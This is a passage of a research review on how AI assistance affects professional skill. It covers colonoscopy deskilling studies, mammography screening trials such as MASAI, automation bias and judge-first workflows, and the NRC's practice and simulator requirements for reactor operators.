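The closest thing to a repeat of the Polish study came from Norway, and Yuichi Mori, one of its leaders, had worked on both. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000.

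| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Each percentage is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain of 4.4 points almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. The rate fell for three of the experienced endoscopists and rose for three others.

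Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the conflict with the Polish result. The Polish doctors worked unaided while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any harm may therefore fade once people stop using AI, which would fit a lapse in effort better than a loss of skill. If so, alternating days might also keep people in the habit of relying on AI, which a quota is meant to prevent.

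Both studies could be right for other reasons. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, and small adenomas may be what the Polish doctors were missing. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. Their results are still compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The result for trainees is even weaker evidence, because three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

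A small Polish study is more encouraging about learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, examined the later independent work of six endoscopists and report that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures. With only six people, individual differences between them may explain the result.

### Randomised hospitals, but no unaided test

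*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) uses far more data, from the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces. Between October 2022 and February 2023, 42 randomly selected facilities received AI devices, and 97 others served as controls. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the control facilities.

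The result counters a suggestion by Budzyń and colleagues that AI looks good in randomised trials partly because the doctors in the comparison group also use AI on other patients and have become worse at working without it. At the VA, the comparison group worked at separate facilities that had not received the devices, and AI still had an advantage of nearly five points. Zhou had already objected that nobody could judge the suggestion without checking who performed the unaided procedures in each trial.

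But Dominitz and colleagues did not test unaided performance. They had no record of whether the AI was on during a given colonoscopy, so they could not identify the unaided ones, and they write that possible deskilling "remains undetermined." *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports a survey of 124 of the endoscopists. About three-quarters said they used AI in more than 80 percent of screening and follow-up colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

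The VA has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, which have about 155 endoscopy units. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that he still wonders whether trainees will learn to look for green boxes instead of polyps. Once every facility has the devices, the VA will no longer have an unexposed group to help answer that question. It could still switch the devices off for a few weeks at randomly chosen sites and compare the results with the same doctors' records from before 2022.

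### AI-free sessions and staged access

Most of the doctors who propose unaided practice don't say how much. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI disabled, and to track performance with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov propose periodic AI-free sessions and formal tests of competence for trainees. Barkun and colleagues suggest that early-career endoscopists practise detection both with and without AI. None of them gives a number of cases or a share of the working week.

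Barkun and colleagues based their suggestion on interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists. The early-career doctors tended to respond to every alert, while most of the late-career ones found the alerts distracting and had stopped using the system. Leaving unaided practice to individual choice may therefore fail, because the people who choose it may be mainly those who already have the skill. The same may be true of pilots who choose to fly by hand.

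Another approach is to have people learn the unaided task first. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, published online in December 2025, sets out the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's position that clinicians who use AI need basic competence in standard procedures. Of those voting, 93 percent agreed. The society relied on expert opinion because it lacked prospective studies. It also lacked the evidence to recommend whether trainees should get AI from the start or only after acquiring basic skills. None of its six agreed statements sets a minimum number of unaided cases, but the society asks centres to monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after introducing AI.

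Pedersen's trial required endoscopists to have performed at least 100 colonoscopies, so that they would be technically adequate. Nobody tested whether 100 was enough to protect a trainee from AI's effects. Pedersen and colleagues cite two studies of ordinary training with higher numbers. In one, trainees' detection improved after more than 140 supervised colonoscopies, and in the other it levelled off after an initial 300. A hospital could reasonably use such figures to decide when a trainee may first switch on the AI, but not to decide how many unaided cases a trained endoscopist needs each year, because learning a skill and keeping it may take very different amounts of practice.

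*The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees get it. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) describes hospitals adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. The Polish and Japanese centres remain the clearest examples of quotas for unaided work, which they adopted for research.

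Doctors also disagree about how much of the old skill to preserve. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Eric Poon of Duke Health asks which skills clinicians need to retain, since "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI is not there. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at MetroHealth, recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they no longer need to, because the technology can handle many of those complications.

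Chehade's example is a fair warning against preserving every skill for its own sake, though it depends on the new technology becoming able to handle its own failures. Fallback is less urgent in colonoscopy than in a cockpit, because a clinic can postpone many examinations if its AI goes down for a day. If the clinic carries on without AI, it may lose little, since the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate was only 2.9 points below their rate with AI. The centres could still work without AI. If AI caused the fall in their unaided rate, the main harm was that they recovered only about half of the 6 lost points even when they used it.

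### How large a quota should be

To choose a quota, a hospital would need to know how unaided detection changes as the share of unaided cases rises. The existing studies give only scattered points:

| Study | Share of cases without AI while it was in use | Timing of the unaided test | Unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 47% | Alternating with AI, over three months | Fell by 6.0 points |
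| Okumura and colleagues | About half | Alternating with AI, over three years | Did not decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues | None of the study cases | After the AI was removed | No significant change |

With similar quotas of unaided work, detection fell at the Polish centres but not at the Japanese one, and the Norwegian endoscopists showed no clear loss after a phase with no quota. Differences in patients, measures and timing could easily explain these results, so the table does not justify abolishing unaided work or setting a quota of 10 percent, 50 percent or any other figure. The FAA also lacked evidence for a specific figure when it advised airlines against fixed quotas of manual flying hours.

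A direct test would randomly assign endoscopists to do different shares of their work unaided, such as none, a tenth, a quarter and a half, and then have all of them work without AI for a while. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the Polish one (28 versus 22 percent), the test would need roughly 800 colonoscopies per group in that final period. Detecting a difference of two points would take about 7,700 per group. Both figures are minimums, because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. The trial would be too large for a single hospital but feasible for a national system the size of the VA, which performs about 240,000 colonoscopies a year.

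Until someone runs such a trial, the Polish centres' automatic switch is worth copying regardless of the number, because it turned the AI off by date and so kept doctors from saving their unaided practice for easy patients. Pilots practise mostly in good weather, and caseworkers who could choose which claims to decide alone might pick the simple ones. The switch also made the problem visible. The Polish centres had hundreds of unaided results to examine within months, whereas AccComp's accountants never worked without their software until the firm removed it. A quota would lose this benefit if nobody looked at the results, and if the problem is slackening effort, looking at them may help more than the practice itself. Patients seen on unaided days may have more adenomas missed, and any quota has to justify that harm.

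## Radiologists who judge before they see the AI's answer

An unaided case quota leaves some patients without the AI's help so that doctors can practise. Breast-screening radiologists could avoid this by judging each image alone and recording a verdict before looking at the AI's answer. This approach, called independent-first judgment, might improve the immediate decision and might also preserve skill over months or years. Most of the experiments test the first effect, and their results are mixed.

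### How radiologists read a screening mammogram

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. A screening examination usually includes two of each breast, one from above and one at an angle. A radiologist looks for signs of cancer, such as a small mass, then clears the woman until her next routine screening or recalls her for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work as interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

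In double reading, two radiologists judge each examination independently, and a consensus meeting can settle disagreements and difficult cases. European guidelines recommend double reading, but according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries have too few experienced breast radiologists to sustain it easily.

AI can enter this process at several points, which leave the radiologist with different amounts of unaided work:

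| Where the AI enters | What happens | Does the radiologist judge without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reading | A risk score decides how many radiologists read the examination | Only if the score stays hidden |
| Beside the reading | The software marks suspicious areas while the radiologist looks | No |
| After the reading | The software checks examinations that radiologists have already judged | Yes |
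| In place of one reader | One radiologist and the software each give a verdict | Only if the software's verdict stays hidden |

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that used the third arrangement. The radiologists could not see the AI's results, and any examination above a set risk score went to the consensus meeting even if the radiologists had cleared it.

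### Fewer readings in the MASAI trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) combined the first two arrangements. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but switched on the software's marks on suspicious areas only at the end of the reading.

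In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2 percent fewer than the 109,692 in the group without AI. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and had almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765).

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening finds no cancer and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio of 0.88 had a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure, but did not prove that it was better. Lund University nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer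 cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. Most of that gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer found later. If some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, the rise in sensitivity overstates the benefit. This is still strong evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two for most women.

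### What the remaining readings teach

A radiologist who used to read 5,000 examinations a year would read about 2,800 if a programme adopted the MASAI method and kept all its staff. A larger share of them would probably involve cancer. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software version that MASAI used gave 87.1 percent of screen-detected cancers the top score. If the same was true in MASAI, about 10 in every 1,000 readings with AI involved a screen-detected cancer, compared with about 5 under double reading. The number of readings involving these cancers would even have risen slightly, because two radiologists still read most of the cancers.

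The radiologist therefore reads fewer normal images. This may do little harm to her ability to recognise a cancer, but she also needs to know the many harmless appearances that can look like one. She also already knows from the score which images deserve suspicion. She gets plenty of practice at deciding whether a flagged examination is a false alarm, but less at noticing something unexpected in a long run of normal ones, which she would have to do if the software failed.

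MASAI did not test whether a radiologist's unaided reading would suffer, because its 16 radiologists kept reading without AI throughout the trial. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. Of all readings in the trial, 64 percent were unaided, a larger share than at the Polish endoscopy centres.

The double-reading group gives a crude check on the radiologists' unaided performance. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, this group had 5.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women when the trial had enrolled about 80,000. The final rate was 5.0, which implies roughly 4.5 per 1,000 among the women who joined later. That would fit a slight loss of unaided skill, but the later rate is based on about 60 cancers, so the drop could easily be chance. Hernström and colleagues suggest instead that AI's advantage grew during the trial because radiologists got used to it.

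Staff numbers are a more certain problem. When the software failed to process 342 examinations, radiologists read them in the standard way. But if a programme cut its staff in line with the lower workload and then lost the AI completely, the remaining radiologists would have to do about 80 percent more readings to restore double reading.

### When the AI's answer comes first

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed how strongly a suggested answer can influence a radiologist. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, along with suggested grades that they said came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

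| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group graded fewer than half the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare accuracy after right suggestions with accuracy after wrong ones, so we can't tell from them how the radiologists would have graded the same 12 images alone. The simulated AI was also wrong on 30 percent of the later images, and the radiologists had just seen it get ten in a row right.

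According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers in a pilot study judged the same 60 cases twice, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published the study in July 2026. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on those images slightly less often and for slightly less time when they used the AI.

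False alarms had the opposite effect. On normal images that the AI had marked, readers' specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21 to 39 percent, perhaps because they found a mark with a low score reassuring. In this experiment, then, the AI made readers less accurate when it failed to mark a cancer. The cases were unusual, since 40 of the 60 contained cancer and the AI had missed 14 of those, so the drop would not be the same size in ordinary screening.

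MASAI's designers wanted the score to influence radiologists, hoping that low scores would prevent false alarms and high ones would prevent missed cancers. They called this a "beneficial bias", and the final results suggest that it worked well overall. But in the comparison of software versions, the version MASAI used had given the top score to only 45.0 percent of interval cancers. Some of the others were probably invisible at screening. For any that were visible, a low score would have encouraged the radiologist to look less carefully when there was a cancer to find.

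### Independent-first judgment, step by step

1. **View.** The radiologist examines the image while the system hides the AI's score and marks. It also hides any ordering of the worklist by risk, which would give away part of the answer.
2. **Record.** She enters her verdict, the location of anything suspicious and how sure she is. The system saves the entry with the time and prevents her from changing it.
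3. **Reveal.** The AI's output appears.
4. **Revise.** She keeps her verdict or enters a second one, with a brief reason for any change.
5. **Log disagreements.** The system stores both verdicts and the AI's, and adds the result of a biopsy or later screening when it becomes available.

MASAI only partly separated the radiologists' judgment from the AI's answer. The radiologists saw the AI's score before they judged the image, and Hernström and colleagues do not describe any record of what the radiologists thought before they switched on the AI's marks.

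Once the true diagnosis is known, the log can show what the AI did to each judgment. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) analyses physicians' second diagnoses in this way:

| First judgment | After seeing the AI: right | After seeing the AI: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stability | Misleading |
| Wrong | Correction | Inefficacy |

An organisation that stores only final verdicts cannot tell whether a radiologist was right from the start or corrected a mistake after seeing the AI's answer. It also cannot tell when she changed a correct answer to a wrong one because of the AI.

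If the AI is a language model, doctors may also need to hide their first judgment from it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that what clinicians tell a model about their assessment changes its advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) saw signs of this in *From Tool to Teammate*, even though they had instructed the model to analyse each case independently first. If the AI has already read the doctor's answer, its agreement is weak evidence that the doctor is right. Software that analyses only the mammogram does not have this problem.

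### Better decisions on the day

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 findings each one showed. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately, and eight had to record provisional diagnoses first. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after working through written cases themselves.

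Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, recruited 199 people online to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from pictures of meals. They tried three ways of making people think before accepting an answer from a simulated AI. People had to judge first, wait 30 seconds, or click to request the answer. The three did not differ significantly, so the table combines them:

| Result | AI's answer first | Person judges first |
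|---|---|---|
| Fogliato: accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Fogliato: accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Fogliato: accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Everett: overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Buçinca: correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% (all three methods) |

*On the findings that radiologists were least likely to dispute.

Judging first made people less likely to accept wrong advice, most clearly in Buçinca's experiment. But even there, people without AI got 49 percent of the questions with wrong advice right, so the forced pause recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Accuracy across all questions was about the same with the pause (57 percent) as when the answer appeared immediately (56 percent).

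The reason is that people who resist bad advice also resist some good advice. In Fogliato's figures, judging first gained 4 points when the AI was wrong and lost 2 when it was right. If w is the share of cases on which the AI is wrong, judging first pays only when:

4w > 2(1 − w), or w > 1/3

The AI in that study was wrong on about 6 percent of all findings. The estimates of 4 and 2 points are too imprecise to treat the threshold as exact, but they show why judging first can improve results only a little when the AI is good. Fogliato's radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 judgments after seeing the AI's answers, including about 5 percent of those on which the AI disagreed with them. When the AI had not flagged something they had found, they said they would ask a colleague about 6 percent of such findings, compared with 11 percent for those who saw the AI's answers first.

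The doctors in Everett's study were more willing to reconsider than the veterinary radiologists. Those who judged first scored 75 percent before seeing the AI's answer and 82 percent afterwards. Their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. GPT-4 gave them a summary of where the two assessments agreed and differed, which may have made it easier to reconsider than the red triangle the veterinary radiologists saw beside a finding. Still, doctors who had the AI's opinion from the start did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Hernström and colleagues likewise suggest that giving radiologists AI information during the reading may partly explain why MASAI found so many more cancers than earlier studies that used AI separately.

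Another way to limit bad advice is to show the AI's answer only when it is likely to be right. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with hospital clinicians and also found more false negatives. The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong, as the Nottingham readers seem to have done with unmarked mammograms. If people judge the case themselves first, they commit to an answer before a missing prediction can mislead them.

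### Time and resistance

Judging first took little extra time. In Fogliato's study, radiologists who judged first spent a median of 152 seconds per image, compared with 139 for those who saw the AI's answer immediately, and the mean times were almost identical. In Everett's study, judging first took doctors 688 seconds per case instead of 631, a difference that became statistically significant only when the researchers left out six people who had not followed the procedure.

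These small differences may not hold in a benefits office. In both experiments, people who saw the AI's answer first still had to work through the case. A caseworker who can approve a finished proposal in two minutes but needs an hour to decide the claim herself would lose nearly all the time the software saves if she had to decide first. Mammography suits this workflow because a reading is short. In the Nottingham study, it took about half a minute with or without marks to check.

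People may also dislike having to judge first. Fogliato's radiologists found the AI useful on 17 percent of images when they had judged first and 36 percent when they had not, though with so few people the difference could be chance. They were also much less likely to say the AI saved them time when they had judged first. In Buçinca's experiment, people who liked and trusted an interface more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between workflows. When the AI was wrong, the forced pause significantly increased fully correct answers only among people who enjoy hard thinking.

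Doctors do not always resist, however. In Everett's trial, 95 percent of the doctors who judged first said they would use the tool in their daily work, almost the same share as in the other group. But they were volunteers in a one-hour session and might feel differently after a thousand cases.

### Whether judging first preserves skill

None of these experiments shows that making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer keeps people in practice. Fogliato, Buçinca and Everett measured decisions during one or two sessions and did not test people months later without the AI.

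The case for a lasting benefit is indirect. A radiologist who judges first searches the image and reaches a verdict herself, so she keeps practising the skill she would need in an outage. She may not get that practice if she only approves the AI's proposals. She also gets a second opinion within seconds, while the true outcome may take months to emerge. That opinion could teach her something if the AI is right, but mislead her if it is wrong.

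But the value of practice depends on effort as well as on the task, as the Polish endoscopists' results on their unaided days suggest. A radiologist who knows that the AI will check her verdict right afterward has even more reason to search less carefully.

The closest evidence on later unaided performance comes from beginners, and it complicates the argument. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Those who had AI help during training were more accurate afterwards, even without it. In a second experiment, AI help with earlier cases also improved later unaided work. Seeing good answers can therefore build beginners' skill, but these results don't show that it would maintain an experienced radiologist's.

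He and colleagues found that people who had AI help in training were more likely to make the same errors as one another than people who had it only while diagnosing. This is a drawback for double reading, where a second reader is useful largely because she misses different cancers from the first. If both learned from the same software, each might still do well on an individual test while the pair caught fewer cancers than pairs used to.

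Longer-term evidence on AI and skill is mixed. He and colleagues cite research in which professional Go players improved their unaided play after studying an AI's moves, and other research in which organisations that adopted clinical recommendation systems learned more slowly from experience. Neither compared judging before seeing the AI's answer with judging after. A screening programme could do so by randomly assigning radiologists to one order or the other for a year, then testing them all on the same images without the AI.

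### When the first entry becomes a token

Asking radiologists to judge first can become another form of rubber-stamping. A tired radiologist might glance at the images, enter "no recall", then reveal the AI's marks and base her real assessment on them. The record would show two judgments, although she put hardly any thought into the first. Screening makes this easy because well over 99 percent of the women screened have no cancer, so someone who entered "no recall" every time without looking would seem extremely accurate.

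Some of this happened even in short experiments. In Everett's trial, all six people who broke the procedure were among the 43 told to judge first. Some pasted only the case into the AI and left out their own answers. Fogliato's form started every likelihood at 0 percent, and about three-quarters of the estimates stayed there. The researchers could not tell whether radiologists considered those findings impossible or had not bothered to move the slider. A form for first judgments should therefore have no default answer.

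Logged first judgments would reveal the decay if someone looked beyond overall accuracy. At MASAI's recall rate of about 2 percent, 5,000 examinations lead to roughly 100 recalls. If a radiologist flags 80 of them in her first entries and the AI prompts the other 20, she is evidently searching the images. If she flags only 20 and the AI prompts 80, she may be waiting for the AI's marks, or the AI may be much better than she is. Her earlier record and those of colleagues who read similar images would help distinguish the two explanations. The time she takes before each first entry would also help, especially if it is always a few seconds, however complicated the image.

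Confirmed cancers are the better check, but they accumulate slowly. The same 5,000 examinations would contain only 25 to 30 cancers detected at screening, so a programme would need several years of one radiologist's results, or pooled results from many, to notice a modest decline. Reading time gives an earlier warning but is easy to fake, because a radiologist who knows it is being recorded can leave an image open while she does something else.

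## Reactor operators, simulators and required practice

The FAA sets no quota for manual flying, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires the reactor operators it licenses to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, rehearse emergencies and pass a practical test every year. Operators do much of the rehearsing on a simulator because they can't cause a real accident for practice.

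eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (2026) contains the US federal rules for licensing reactor operators, as of July 2026. An operator's licence lets a person work the controls that directly change a reactor's power or its reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction grows or dies down. A senior operator may also direct others who work these controls. Each licence lasts six years and covers only the facility for which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued it.

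### A minimum number of shifts

To stay active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. This is 56 or 60 hours, about 11 percent of a full-time job, so the requirement hardly affects someone who works in the control room every week. It presumably matters more to managers and instructors who hold a licence but spend most of their time elsewhere.

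A shift counts only if the operator fills a crew position that requires a licence, carries out its duties and is responsible for them. But the operator does not have to move any controls. If the reactor runs steadily all quarter, she can meet the minimum mainly by watching instruments, much as a caseworker might approve one correct proposal after another. The pilots' 90-day rule at least counts takeoffs and landings, which require some flying.

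The minimum also allows long gaps between shifts. An operator could work seven shifts in the first week of January and seven more in the last week of June, and stay active despite about five and a half months away.

An operator who misses the minimum must complete at least 40 hours of shift work under a licensed colleague before she returns. During those hours she must tour the whole plant and complete all required shift-handover procedures. These tasks restore the knowledge of current conditions that Bainbridge distinguished from skill.

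The NRC requires much less practice from operators of research and other non-power reactors, who need only four hours a quarter and six supervised hours after a lapse. The lower figures suggest that the NRC adjusted the amount of practice to the danger or difficulty of the work, but Part 55 cites no evidence for either set of numbers.

### Rehearsing rare events

Seven quiet shifts teach an operator little about a burst pipe. The NRC therefore also requires a continuing series of requalification programmes, each lasting no more than two years. The standard programme includes lectures, a written examination, an annual operating test and practice on 27 control tasks and plant events:

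| How often | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 12 | Shutting down the reactor, changing its power with the control rods in manual, loss of coolant, loss of electrical power |
| Every two years | 15 | Control rods that will not move, a broken main steam line, a failed nuclear instrument, a faulty automatic control system that affects reactivity |

An operator would complete 117 rehearsals over a six-year licence if every item applied to the plant, but the real number is lower because some items apply only to certain reactor designs. Operators may use a simulator for any item they do not perform at the plant. They can practise a shutdown on the real reactor when one is due, but a simulator is the only sensible choice for a loss of coolant.

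Several of these items directly prepare operators for losing automation. Operators practise manually controlling equipment that an automatic system might otherwise control, and responding when such a system malfunctions. Senior operators get credit for directing a task while someone else performs it, which suits their role in an emergency but gives them less practice at the controls.

In addition to the rehearsals, the NRC requires operators to review all the abnormal and emergency procedures on a regular schedule. This reading is the part of the programme most like reviewing finished work. Under the standard programme, an operator who had read the procedure for a loss of coolant would still have to rehearse one in the simulator.

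Not every plant has to follow the list, because the NRC may instead approve a programme based on a "systems approach to training". Under this approach, the company that runs the plant analyses the job, sets learning objectives, designs training to meet them and checks whether trainees have mastered them. It then revises the training according to how people perform at work. AccComp did no such checking, so it had no way to discover that its courses were failing.

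Operators have to pass the annual operating test whichever programme their plant uses. The test samples tasks such as recognising alarms, interpreting instruments, controlling the plant in an emergency and working as part of the control-room team. Companies can run the test themselves, though the NRC may give its own. If an operator fails, the NRC may require more training before she returns to duty.

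The standard simulator copies one plant's control room, including its consoles, and lets crews use that plant's own procedures. For use in operating tests, it must respond as the real plant would be expected to and be able to run every listed event that applies to the plant's design. The company has to test the simulator throughout its life and correct any discrepancies, because operators might otherwise become skilled at running an outdated version of the plant.

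The NRC may soon change some of these requirements. In September 2026 it proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The proposal would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff, but gHale's summary does not mention the shift minimum or the rehearsals. The proposal is probably the rule through which the NRC had planned to revise Part 55, as described in its February slides, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026). *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026), last updated in May, gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date for the final version of that rule.

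### What live work adds to simulation

Working shifts keeps an operator familiar with the current state of the equipment, her colleagues and how crews hand over to each other. A simulator lets her practice responding to accidents she may never see in her career. An operator with only one kind of practice would be poorly prepared. To handle a steam-line break, for example, she needs both to have practiced the response and to know whether a valve she would use is closed for maintenance.

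A benefits office similarly needs both. Caseworkers who practised only on old claims would gradually lose touch with the current forms, the backlog and the questions claimants are now asking. Some live work is therefore worth keeping, but caseworkers do not have to check every claim. Required review applies to each output, whereas the NRC's minimum applies to each person. An office could have every caseworker handle live claims for 56 hours a quarter and let the software decide the rest, unless it needed people to check those for errors.

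Approving proposals might not even provide this familiarity. The NRC counts only shifts on which an operator performs the duties of her position. A caseworker who clicks "approve" without reading the file learns nothing about current claims.

These requirements reflect what one cautious regulator considers necessary. They don't show that the combination works, or which part of it matters most. Gan and Gan note that such rules count practice and test people at fixed intervals. A pass shows only what an operator could do at the time of the test. Gan and Gan argue that the organisation instead needs to secure a stated level of unaided detection for as long as it takes help to arrive.

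### Evidence from medical training

Medical schools have compared simulators with ordinary work more directly. In 2011, McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues published a meta-analysis of studies that compared traditional clinical education with simulation and deliberate practice. They concluded that simulation with deliberate practice was better for acquiring specific clinical skills, according to *Simulations as a mode of clinical training in healthcare professions*, a review for speech therapists and audiologists.

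*Simulation-Based Mastery Learning with Deliberate Practice Improves Clinical Performance in Spinal Anesthesia* lists five elements of deliberate practice: motivated learners, well-defined objectives, precise measurement of performance, focused repetition and informative feedback in real time. Some of the benefit McGaghie and colleagues found may therefore come from the way people practised and not from the simulator. A caseworker approving proposals gets plenty of repetition, but it is rarely focused, nobody measures her own judgment, and she seldom finds out whether she was right. An office could add measurement and feedback to this live work.

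The meta-analysis also concerns people acquiring a skill, while the argument for required review is mostly about keeping one. Vlasblom and colleagues (2020), whom Gan and Gan cite, found that skill retention in safety-critical professions depends on initial training, practice or refreshers, and the complexity of the task. This supports refresher training in general, but it means no single schedule will suit every task. A caseworker might need to rehearse a complicated overpayment more often than a simple change of address.

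Comparisons of simulators with ordinary training can easily be unfair. The spinal anaesthesia study by Udani and colleagues gave all learners the usual curriculum but gave only half of them simulator training as well. Walsh (2014), in a published *Comment* on the study, objected that people who receive more good teaching can be expected to do better. A fair comparison with required review would give both groups equal time. One group might spend an hour a week deciding archived claims while the other spent an hour a week approving live proposals, and then both would decide new claims without the software.

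Nursing schools have come closer to testing simulation as a substitute. *The Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Versus Patient‐Based Clinical Education in Nursing* found three studies that compared whole courses with more and less simulation. In two studies, one of which measured pass rates in the licensing examination, the groups did about equally well. In the third, students who had more simulation did better. None of the three suggests that more simulation does harm, but three studies of students are weak evidence about experienced staff.

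The same review found that few studies explained who ran the simulations. Thirty-one gave no details of how those staff had been trained, and only two of the other 11 explained it. The omission matters because a session's value depends heavily on feedback. A caseworker learns much more from a trainer who can find the step where her reasoning failed than from one who can only tell her that her answer was wrong.

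### When people expect the fault

Pilots can do well in a drill and still be unprepared for the real event. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) found that airline pilots handled abnormal events well when they expected them and worse when surprised. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail is already paying attention and knows which procedure to recall.

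Reactor training has the same weakness. The list of events is public, and each event is repeated every year or two. The NRC forbids people from compromising its tests, which should keep operators from learning the exact scenario in advance, but they still enter the simulator expecting something to go wrong.

Trainers can reduce this problem by changing the order of events, introducing faults slowly, combining two faults or giving misleading early signs. They also need to run some sessions in which nothing fails, because otherwise people practise working out which fault they have but never whether there is one. A caseworker whose practice claims all contain a trap would learn to look for traps and might start rejecting sound claims.

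A simulator can hardly reproduce the long quiet stretches in which people stop paying attention. Trainers would have to simulate all six hours of a dull shift to find out whether an operator would notice a slow leak in the sixth, and she would still know that she was in a simulator. Drills therefore prepare operators better for an announced outage than for a silent failure.

### How often, and how varied

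Annual practice may be too rare. *Procedural skill retention and decay* measured how fast skills with a motor component decay, and at that rate someone would lose nearly one standard deviation of accuracy between yearly rehearsals. A person who only just passed the test would fall below the required standard almost immediately and stay there until the next session. Reactor operators probably lose less, because events share instruments and procedures and rehearsing one gives some practice in others.

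Practice also needs variety, because training on a few familiar faults may not carry over to others, as Casner's 2014 study suggested. If caseworkers see the same ten practice claims each year, they may remember the answers without getting better at deciding claims. A useful set would include both ordinary and hard claims and would change between sessions. It would also include some claims unlike any the caseworkers had practised, to test whether they could apply what they had learned.

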